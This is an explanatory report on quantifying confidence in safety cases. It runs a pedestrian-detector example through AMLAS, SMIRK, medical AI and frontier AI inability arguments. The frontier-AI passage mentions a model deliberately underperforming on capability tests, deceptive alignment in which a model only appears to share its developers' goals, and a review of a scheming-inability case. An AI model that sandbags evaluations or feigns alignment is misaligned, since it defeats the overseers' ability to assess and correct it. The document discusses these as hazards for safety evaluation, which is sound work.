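Hafver and colleagues consider this objection. They reply that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, so the presence of any uncertainty is a reason to refine the argument further. (With the usual tables, an uncertain claim doesn't always make the top claim uncertain, since a false claim beside it can make the top claim false. But it does prevent a chain of "and" steps from being true.)

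They also show how their rule could become a calculation that does rank gaps. If a probability of 0.5 represents complete ignorance, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

where C is the claim, A the sub-argument and B the justification. Suppose the maker gives the sub-argument for G4 a probability of 50%, because it has no idea how the winter tests will go, and gives the justification 90%. G4 then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Perfecting the justification would leave G4 at 50%, while winter tests that raised the sub-argument to 95% would raise G4 to 90.5%. The maker should therefore start with the winter tests.

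Hafver and colleagues warn against using this formula, because probabilities suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports. The formula also gives a claim a probability of 50% even when the justification in its argument is worthless, which is too high for a claim that a car is safe.

The reply to the objection is reasonable if the question is whether a case is finished. But it doesn't help a maker with one testing team decide whether to work on hail or snow first, because "more work is needed" is true of both. It also doesn't help a regulator decide whether a gap is tolerable.

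Both methods let people deal with minor gaps before calculating values for the claims above. In DNV's method, the car's maker could treat adequate performance in hail as an assumption if the car reliably detects hail and slows down. In Assurance 2.0, it could accept the doubt about hail as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby grade these risks by severity. Developers have to fix or reduce *significant* risks. They can accept *minor* ones if there aren't too many (10 might be acceptable, but not 100), and *negligible* ones even in large numbers. The objection is therefore weaker against the methods as a whole than against their rules for combining values. But the grades depend on human judgement, and the rules will not correct the mistake if someone wrongly grades snow as minor.

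The methods also don't rank the remaining gaps. The maker could try assuming one open claim at a time to see what changes. But G1 stays unsupported whether the maker assumes G5 or G7, because the other claim is still open. If the maker looks only at G1, neither gap seems to matter, although closing both would make G1 true.

The developer can at least tell reviewers which gap it considers more serious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model is unable to secretly pursue its own goals. It recommends that reviewers ask developers which parts of a case are weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view before seeing the answer.

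Developers could instead estimate confidence numerically, but it isn't clear when they may do so. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) requires them to resolve unfinished parts and defeaters before assigning any probabilities, so the probabilities can't be used to rank open claims. A 2024 report by Bloomfield and colleagues, however, allows developers to calculate approximate confidence in an open case to decide where to work next.

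## Numerical confidence in a partly complete case

Suppose the carmaker wants to calculate a confidence for G1, the claim that its pedestrian detector is acceptably safe, while G5 and G7 are still open. Its assessors have a confidence of 0.98 in G2, 0.97 in G3 and 0.95 in G6. The result for G1 can be 0.90, 0.73 or zero on the same evidence, depending on how they treat the two open claims.

These figures are subjective probabilities. A confidence of 0.95 in G6 means that the assessors consider G6 95% likely to be true, not that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians.

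A claim can also contain its own probability. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident in the claim that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call reasoning about the miss rate *internal*, because it is part of the argument, and the assessor's confidence *external*, because the assessor adds it from outside. The methods below all deal with external confidence.

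### The product rule and the sum of doubts

If every step in the argument is deductive, G1 is true whenever all the claims beneath it are true. Confidence in G1 should therefore be at least the probability that they are all true together. For two claims A and B, that probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. If A and B are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B | A) is the same as P(B) and

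P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Extending this to more claims gives the product rule, which multiplies all the confidences together.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest a way to use the product without assuming independence. All the claims in a sound case must be true, so anyone assessing B already assumes A, and the probability they give for B is P(B | A). Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some people will find this too aggressive. The carmaker can't use this approach yet, because its case isn't sound while G5 and G7 are open.

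The more cautious rule starts from doubt, which is one minus confidence. A and B fail to be true together only if at least one of them is false. The probability of that is no more than the two doubts added together, since adding them counts the situations where both claims are false twice. Therefore

P(A and B) ≥ 1 − [doubt(A) + doubt(B)]

with zero as the lowest possible value. This is the sum-of-doubts rule. It holds however the claims depend on each other, but it is exact only in the worst case, when no two claims are ever false at the same time.

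The table applies both rules to G1, treating the reasoning steps themselves as certain.

| Treatment of G5 and G7 | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Zero confidence in each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 for each | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.90 for each | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The treatment of the gaps matters much more than the choice of rule, and none of the four treatments is satisfactory. Leaving out the open claims gives the probability that the three finished claims are true, not the confidence in G1. The figure of 0.90 is a guess, and a probability of zero means the assessors are certain that G5 and G7 are false, although nobody has tested either.

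People often use 0.50 to represent ignorance, but the result then depends on how the author divides the claims. If the maker splits G7 into one claim for fog and one for snow and assigns each 0.50, the product rule gives the pair only 0.25.

Under both rules, removing any branch of the argument also raises the figure at the top, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. If the maker has guessed 0.90 for G5 and G7 and then deletes G7, the product for G1 rises from 0.73 to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the step above the deleted branch is no longer deductive, so people have to repair the argument and assess it again. A manager who sees only the two figures won't realise that the argument needs repair.

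Both the product rule and the sum of doubts give too little confidence in large cases. With 500 claims at the bottom of the argument and 99% confidence in each, the product rule gives the top claim less than 1% confidence, and the sum of doubts gives it zero. In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use.

### Bayesian networks for claims that depend on each other

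G6 and G7 could both be false for the same reason. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the cameras on production cars differ from the test cameras in a way that makes both claims false, and that any other doubts about the two claims are independent. If the maker has an overall confidence of 0.95 in G6 and 0.90 in G7, the probability that both are true is

0.96 × (0.95 ÷ 0.96) × (0.90 ÷ 0.96) ≈ 0.89

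The product rule gives about 0.86, because it counts the doubt about the cameras twice.

Larger versions of this calculation can use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example includes the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the program's output is correct. With their invented probabilities, an incorrect program would pass its tests 33% of the time. If the developers first had to show that the specification was testable, which makes a good oracle more likely, that figure would fall to 13%. The labels in the carmaker's test set serve as the oracle, so a similar network could show how much wrong labels would weaken the test report.

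Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air". They think the main benefit is finding out which doubts affect which results. An assurance case doesn't contain the dependencies, so software can't generate a useful network from the diagram alone. The network also needs a starting probability for G7, which would again be a guess.

### Separating ignorance from disbelief

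A probability of 0.50 for G7 could mean that nobody has tested the detector in snow, or that the maker ran extensive tests with evenly mixed results. Dempster-Shafer theory represents these two situations differently by dividing a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either". Belief in a claim is the amount assigned to "true". Plausibility is that amount plus the amount assigned to "could be either", so it is the highest confidence the evidence allows.

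Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three amounts but calls them belief, disbelief and uncertainty. DNV's three-valued method also has a value for uncertainty, but no degrees of it. The maker's opinion of G7 might be one of the following, where the figures are invented.

| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Range from belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
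| No winter tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Good winter tests | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Bad winter tests | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Many tests, mixed results | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The maker then needs a way to combine G7 with G6. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces formulas by Cyra and Górski for a step in which the claims are each necessary and together sufficient for the conclusion. If the step itself is certain, belief in the conclusion is the product of the beliefs in the claims, and its plausibility is the product of their plausibilities. Suppose belief and plausibility are both 0.95 for G6. Belief and plausibility for G4 are then 0 and 0.95 before the winter tests, 0.86 and 0.93 after good ones, and 0.05 and 0.10 after bad ones.

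If the maker is also completely ignorant about G5, the same calculation gives G1 a range from 0 to 0.90. Giving the open claims zero confidence produced the lower figure, and leaving them out produced the upper one. The range is a better answer than either figure because it shows how much confidence in G1 depends on the missing evidence. But the upper end is correct only if each claim is necessary. If the detector could fail the standard in G7 and still be acceptably safe, the plausibility of G1 would be higher than 0.90.

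Dempster-Shafer theory also has a rule for combining several sources of evidence about one claim. Before winter, the maker could collect two weak sources for G7:

| Source | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on simulated snow | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A few foggy images from another city | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both, combined | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Dempster's rule multiplies each amount from one source by each amount from the other. It discards the combinations in which one source supports the claim and the other contradicts it, which here total 0.14, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Uncertainty falls by about half. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, an assumption that would be false if, for example, the maker had used the foggy images to build the simulator.

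Bloomfield and Rushby consider these methods plausible for weighing evidence but not for the reasoning built on it. They also note that critics have questioned Dempster's rule and researchers have proposed many replacements, so the result depends on which rule an assessor picks.

### Assurance claim points and confidence arguments

Assessors can also explain in words why a step deserves trust, using the separate confidence arguments that Hawkins and colleagues proposed. The black rectangles that mark where these arguments apply are *assurance claim points*. Each one has a label, such as ACP1, that links it to a confidence argument with its own top goal, "Sufficient confidence exists at ACP1". The detector's case could have these three:

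| Point | Position | What the confidence argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | The step from G6 and G7 to G4 | The two claims cover every safety requirement, including any for night driving |
| ACP2 | The arrow between G6 and its test report | The labels are correct, and no test images were also in the training set |
| ACP3 | The link between G1 and the operating domain | The description matches the streets and weather the cars will encounter |

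G7 has no supporting arrow, so there is nowhere beneath it to put an assurance claim point. A confidence argument at ACP1 can explain why the case needs G7, but it can't replace the missing tests.

Confidence arguments can have gaps of their own. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, work through one for a tiny program made of four blocks of code. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully, and the claim is that no block contains a serious error. As in the researchers' keypad example, the main argument looks finished, but the confidence argument lists eight doubts:

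| Doubts | Number | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| A block may never run correctly | 4 | 3, by the test |
| The reasoning may be invalid | 1 | 1, by a proof |
| The test may be untrustworthy, for example because it used an old version of the program | 3 | 0 |

The four remaining doubts appear in the confidence argument as goals with hollow diamonds.

Goodenough and colleagues use the same program to show why they prefer counting doubts to estimating probabilities. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error, confidence is 0.996 before testing and 0.999 afterwards, so the test seems to add almost nothing. By contrast, the count of eliminated doubts about the blocks rises from zero to three out of four. However, the count depends on how the author sets out the argument. The program has only two possible paths, so if the argument were about paths, the same test would eliminate one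 doubt out of two.

Writing confidence arguments also takes a lot of work. Graydon and Holloway found that one method required at least 51 GSN elements for every item of evidence. The detector's three items would need at least 153 elements to support a main argument with seven goals. In a large case, the authors would have to concentrate their confidence arguments on the points where a mistake would be most dangerous.

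### Graydon and Holloway's test of 12 methods

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, collected 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. The researchers tried to reproduce each proposal's worked example, then changed some of the inputs to see whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that supporters couldn't easily blame a bad result on misuse of the method.

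They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the test. Bloomfield and Rushby overstated this result in 2024 when they wrote that all 12 had failed.

One counterexample resembles the problem of open claims. In it, a Dempster-Shafer method averages the scores for a system's 21 hazards. For one hazard, an engineer has entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so the proof doesn't show that the hazard has been eliminated. Belief in the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still accepts the argument, because the good evidence about the other 20 hazards keeps the average high.

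Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that belief fell to 0.079. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because 0.079 is the sum of the scores for the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. How an author divides up hazards does affect the result, but much less than the published figure suggests.

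Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network in which a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. It varies only one input, the confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the developers had missed some hazards would still be 86% confident in the system's safety.

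#### Replies to the counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway anticipate that supporters could say a method works well except in a few unusual cases. Supporters would then need studies of typical assessors using it on typical arguments. Supporters could also say that assessors need some method and have nothing better. Graydon and Holloway answer that an unproven number may be riskier than an unproven judgement in words, because its precision encourages people to trust it.

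Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked. In an experiment on one method, 31 Master's students rated simple arguments, and their ratings typically differed from the method's by between two-thirds of a category and slightly more than one category. The researchers had used the same ratings to set the method's parameters, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the method works. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured only their opinions. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

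Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the hidden gap couldn't get through Assurance 2.0, because reviewers would reject the weak claim before anyone calculated a probability. That is true of G7, which plainly has no support. In less obvious cases, the reply holds only if reviewers recognise that a claim is too weak to count as true.

Their reply about the hazard list is stronger. They treat the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiply the 90% confidence in the claims about hazards A and B by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives 89.9%, 76.5% and 0.09% for the three rows of the table, so an assessor who distrusts the list ends up with almost no confidence in the system.

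Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about dividing claims. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten claims with 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. But a claim that one hazard is under control is at least as likely to be true as a claim that it and nine others are, so confidence needn't fall when an author splits a claim about hazards. A better answer is to weight each claim by its share of the risk, as their method allows. If the ten smaller claims share the weight of the original one, the result stays at 72.5%.

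### Why Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the other methods fail because they use one calculation both to decide whether an argument holds and to measure how strong it is. An average can't show that a necessary claim has no support. Assurance 2.0 therefore uses logic and the search for defeaters to decide whether the argument holds, and assigns numbers only once reviewers have judged the case sound. Developers can then use the numbers for more limited purposes, such as comparing two arguments, finding claims that are true but relatively weak, or deciding how much testing to omit for a less critical system.

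Their 2025 report replaces the two older rules with several, and the choice depends on why the claims support the one above.

| How the claims relate | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole conclusion in a different way | Multiply the doubts | 95% from testing and 90% from analysing the code give 99.5% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Take an average weighted by risk | 90%, 95% and 80% for parts with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk give 90.5% |
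| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 90%, 85% and 80% give 90% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, each assuming the earlier claims are true | 48%, 81% and 56% give 22% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in any side-claim. In the first example, 90% confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient reduces the 99.5% to just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

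The weighted average can mislead anyone who skips the soundness check. Suppose dry and rainy weather accounts for 80% of the risk from the detector, and fog and snow for 20%. If confidence is 0.95 in G6 and zero in G7, the weighted average gives G4 a confidence of 0.76, whereas the old product rule gives zero. The new rule may be more accurate for a finished case, but it can hide a gap in an unfinished one. The averages that Graydon and Holloway tested also hid gaps.

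The last example in the table comes from work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They estimated a 48% confidence that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day, 81% that the developer would then revise its safety case within five days, and 56% that it would take the system offline within one more day. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence in the whole claim, and multiplying the three confidences gives about 22%. The estimates are still matters of judgement, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each one already assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so the product is exactly right here.

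The carmaker could use this rule if it replaced G5 with the weaker claim that it will notice and respond to a fall in performance. If it were 90% confident of noticing in time and 80% confident of withdrawing the cars once it noticed, its confidence in the new claim would be 72%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show how confidence in a case affects the estimated risk of using the system:

R = P × R(right) + (1 − P) × R(wrong)

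P is the probability that the argument is correct, R(right) is the risk if it is, and R(wrong) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the carmaker argues that the detector will cause one serious accident in 10 million hours of driving, but the true rate would be one in 10,000 hours if the argument were wrong. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about one accident in 100,000 hours. That is 100 times the rate the carmaker argued for, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The Dempster-Shafer calculation gave 90% as the top of the range for G1 while G5 and G7 are open. At the bottom of that range, the risk is one accident in 10,000 hours.

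## What published machine learning safety cases leave open

The pedestrian detector's two unsupported claims are marked with hollow diamonds, which makes them easy to find. Published ML safety cases have similar gaps, but the unsupported claim is usually assumed to be true, passed to the team responsible for the whole system, or declared out of scope.

### AMLAS and the claims it passes to the wider system

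AMLAS divides the assurance of an ML component into six stages. At the end of each stage the developer fills in a GSN argument pattern, and the six completed patterns form the component's safety case. The patterns that Paterson and colleagues published in 2025 contain 34 goals and 17 solutions.

| Stage | Top claim of the pattern, shortened | Goals | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it | 1 | 0 |
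| 2. Requirements | The development of the model satisfies those requirements | 5 | 1 |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | 6 | 4 |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies its ML safety requirement | 9 | 4 |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements once it is in the system | 6 | 3 |

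In AMLAS, all 17 solutions are placeholders in curly brackets, such as "{Test results}", but only five of the 34 goals contain blanks. A developer who adopts it therefore gets most of the claims already written but has to produce all the evidence.

The patterns contain a single assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the component's safety requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) states that the safety case for the whole system should provide a full argument and evidence for this assumption. If nobody writes that argument, the component's safety case can look finished even though its requirements have not been justified. An author could make the dependence clearer by replacing A1.1 with a goal marked "to be supported by contract" in GSN.

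The scoping pattern also refers to four documents as context, including descriptions of the system and its operating environment. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers may need to justify their confidence in each document, but leave those arguments out to keep the pattern clear.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, the forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, places three claims about deployment in the wider system argument, beside the claim about the model. They cover integrating the model into the system, monitoring it in use and managing updates. AMLAS brings integration and monitoring into Stage 6, which developers repeat for every update.

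Stage 6 still includes little about what happens in service. Its three solutions are a report on the deployment platform, an integration test plan and the results of those tests. One goal is the claim that a "through-life assurance process" will deal with any deployment assumptions that stop being true. For this goal, Paterson and colleagues suggest that the log of deployment assumptions could show that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. Like the carmaker's monitoring plan, the log would show only what the developer intends to monitor.

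### The Dstl templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates are meant for fairly modest systems, such as an autonomous vehicle carrying equipment over well-managed terrain. They use Claims-Arguments-Evidence and cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, an ML sensor, and changes to the system over time.

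The Dstl templates start at a higher level than AMLAS. Their top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe, and this claim depends on a side-claim that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour. A user of the templates therefore has to argue for what AMLAS assumes in A1.1, by showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

| Issue | AMLAS | Dstl templates |
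|---|---|---|
| Are the system's safety requirements right? | An assumption, for the system's safety case to support | A template of its own |
| What could be wrong with the argument? | No defeaters in the patterns | A list of defeaters for each of the five templates |
| What happens when the system changes? | Developers repeat Stage 6 | A template of its own |
| What is missing? | Most system-level safety work | The human role, ML platforms and ethical principles |

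Bloomfield and colleagues list the three subjects in the last cell as significant issues that the templates don't fully address. They single out ML platforms and implementations as important because of their findings on disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car's automation gives up control.

The templates also often omit side-claims for brevity, and come with a warning that a real case would have to state and justify them. An engineer who copies a template without reading the warning could produce a case whose diagram looks complete but has an unsupported inference at nearly every step.

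### SMIRK, an openly published AMLAS case

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, is probably the most useful case for checking how AMLAS works in practice. A radar detects objects, and a neural network decides from camera images whether they are pedestrians. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects inputs that look unlike the training data, and SMIRK then leaves control to the driver instead of braking. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the code, the data and what they call a complete safety case for the ML component.

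SMIRK's safety argument has 33 goals. It keeps assumption A1.1 from the AMLAS pattern but cites a hazard analysis to support it, so the assumption is better founded than in the pattern alone. The text accompanying the diagrams identifies evidence for nearly every branch, but none for the deployment-stage goal that the component satisfies its safety requirements in operation. SMIRK has operated only in a simulator, so the closest available evidence would be the simulated system tests, in which the car avoided a collision in 23 of 25 scenarios with pedestrians. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car barely slowed down before the collision.

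As evidence for some of their claims, Borg and colleagues tested the model on internal test images, which the developers used while choosing a model, and on independent verification images.

| Measure | Limit | Internal data, without and with cage | Verification data, without and with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% and 0.31% | 0.18% and 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% and 0.012% | 0.21% and 0.015% |
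| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.21% and 0.24% | 0.13% and 2.3% |

Without the cage, the model produces too many false detections. On the internal data, the cage seemed to do almost no harm, since it wrongly rejected only 21 of about 135,000 correctly detected pedestrians. On the verification data, it wrongly rejected 2,762 of about 198,000, roughly 90 times the internal rate. All the pedestrians wrongly rejected in the verification data were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 were men.

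SMIRK still meets every limit, so the claim that the model satisfies its requirements is settled. But a reviewer who saw only that the tests had passed would miss a large difference between two data sets for the same small operating domain. The reviewer should ask why the safety cage rejects men at close range, and whether SMIRK would still meet the limits on a third data set.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their simulator. Its scenes contain only scripted objects, so the model's data included very few kinds of objects other than pedestrians. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature. The researchers haven't systematically analysed how the case would transfer to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most.

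### A hazard that appeared in hospital use

The medical case shows what can happen to an AMLAS argument after deployment. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill, White and several colleagues (2025) discuss software that had already passed regulatory review. They argue that approval gives confidence in how a developer built a system, but that new hazards can arise from how a hospital fits it into its clinical procedures or combines it with other systems.

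Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to prostate cancer diagnosis. The team learned only through deployment that the software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The original hazard analysis didn't include this error, so A1.1 had been at least partly false, and the team had to return to Stage 1 and reassess the hazards.

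Hospitals can limit the danger while they collect this kind of evidence. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes how three sites in Britain's National Health Service introduced one such system, Paige Prostate, in phases. The study included 1,613 cases, and pathologists used the AI in 1,049 of them. In the second and third phases, they had to diagnose each case and lock their report before seeing the AI's output. They then resolved any disagreements before authorising the final report. This made an unexpected software error less likely to reach a patient unnoticed.

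### Inability arguments for frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier AI models leave much larger parts of the argument open, and their authors usually present them as sketches or templates. Many use an inability argument, which holds that a model can't cause a certain kind of serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of this type but explicitly doesn't claim that it would be "sufficient or sound".

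A more detailed version, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, concerns cyberattacks. It works as follows:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker. In the worked example, it helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack. These are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
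3. The developer sets a threshold, such as the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Evaluators test the model. If it can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, they conclude that this route to harm is closed.

The template covers only one route to harm in detail. The top claim, that the system is safe overall, and the claims about other risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, are out of scope. Three side-claims lower in the argument are assumptions without evidence.

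| Assumption | Could it be false? |
|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks | No, because "novel" here means "not conventional" |
| If the tasks and thresholds are adequate, nothing else about the proxy tasks matters | Yes |
| Poor testing technique and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons why a test would understate its abilities | Yes |

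In SACM, the first would be axiomatic. The other two are substantive claims about how well people understand AI testing, and treating all three alike hides this difference.

In an inability argument, careless testing tends to favor the developer, who wants the model to fail. With G6, by contrast, a faulty test that made the detector perform badly would delay the carmaker's launch. For inability arguments, Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools and training it further on similar tasks.

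The template lists eight defeaters and suggests ways to mitigate several, such as setting cautious thresholds, but leaves the full answers to whoever writes a real case. Two of the eight concern novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance. One is that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and the other is that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The template supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

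In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this part of the template because evidence supports the claim directly, without an argument to explain why it is enough. Their criticism is partly about notation, since the accompanying text explains the purpose of each item. But an argument would have exposed a real weakness, because the three items could show that the developer is ready to react to a novel attack without showing that the risk is acceptable. For example, a developer that has released the model openly can't take every copy offline.

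Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that frontier safety cases rely mostly on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Their GSN example therefore includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It supports the claim that a model "does not lead to catastrophic impact" by examining two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Examining two hazards can't establish a claim that broad, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards a frontier safety case should include.

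Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for the field. They don't know how a developer could tell whether it had identified every relevant route to harm, or how many types of test would be enough.

### Four gaps that recur

Most of these cases have the same four gaps, each corresponding to a claim about the pedestrian detector. Ordinary work could close part of each gap, but there is no accepted method for closing the rest.

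| Gap | Detector's claim | What more work could do | What has no accepted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of the requirements | G2 | Supply the system-level argument that A1.1 relies on | Showing that the hazards and the description of the operating domain are complete |
| Representativeness of the data | G3 | Collect missing images and correct labels | Deciding how much data, and of what kinds, a safety claim needs |
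| Robustness outside the test set | G7 | Test in the missing conditions | Proving how a large network behaves under all realistic variations |
| Behaviour after deployment or retraining | G5 | Monitor the system and test each new version | Showing before launch that performance will last |

#### Requirements

Developers have to turn a safety requirement into something they can measure. Paterson and colleagues do this for a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They turn these into a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so two models with the same score can make different mixes of these errors.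 The developer has to show that any model that meets the threshold also meets all three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

The original figures need a justification too. One way to set them is to estimate how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss. More testing of the model can't show that this is the right comparison. DNV's crack detector had the same problem.

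Safety requirements can be even harder to write in medicine. When researchers applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, they struggled most with the first two stages. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment was before they could write a requirement about it.

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that current methods can produce precise requirements for tasks like recognising objects, because the range of possible inputs is so large. They recommend agreeing on an acceptable threshold and justifying any shortfall. An agreed threshold makes the requirement testable, but it could still be set at the wrong level.

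#### Data

The stop-sign example also shows how quickly data requirements grow. It varies six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is obscured, and how badly the sign is damaged. The first three have four levels each and the others have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues require samples of every viable combination. At 100 images each, that could mean 172,800 images of stop signs alone. The list doesn't include snow, and adding it at four levels would raise the number of combinations to 6,912.

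A developer with enough money could collect most of these images or generate them artificially, as the example does for heavy rain. It's harder to justify the list or the figure of 100. Paterson and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. For simulated data, Borg and colleagues also ask how to specify the objects that a model should learn to ignore. Real roads already contain such objects, including statues, posters and shop mannequins, but SMIRK's developers had to think of each object and add it to the simulation.

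Frontier developers face a similar problem with proxy tasks. Experiments with people could show whether success at capture-the-flag challenges predicts success at real attacks. But Goemans and colleagues point out that study volunteers may not share criminals' motivation or constraints.

#### Robustness

Winter tests for G7 can't cover every kind of fog, so the carmaker might also want a mathematical proof for the conditions between the tests, which formal verification can sometimes provide. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that adds increasing amounts of artificial fog to each test image and finds the level at which the model could start to make mistakes. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5.

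The developer then has to show that fog on the road never exceeds 0.5, and that artificial fog affects the model in the same way as real fog. The proof also covers only variations of the images in the verification set. Many industrial networks can't be verified this way because the techniques need too much computing power. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for SMIRK because they considered formal methods too immature for a model that complex.

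#### Deployment and retraining

If the carmaker retrains the detector on new images of snow, the old test report under G6 is no longer evidence about the new model. Training involves chance, so the new model will differ from the old one even if most of the data are the same, and it might be better in snow but worse in rain. The carmaker can close this gap before release by repeating the tests, which is tedious but needs no new method.

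Monitoring is more difficult. A missed pedestrian is one the car didn't detect, so the car can't easily record the miss. The maker could compare the camera with other sensors or have people review recordings, but these checks can miss pedestrians too. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to monitor a system so that its requirements and test evidence stay valid throughout its life.

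### Is some uncertainty unavoidable?

The safety researcher Simon Burton argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable when a system operates in a complex environment. If he is right, no maker of a detector for city streets could close every gap in the safety case, and a regulator who required this would never approve such a detector.

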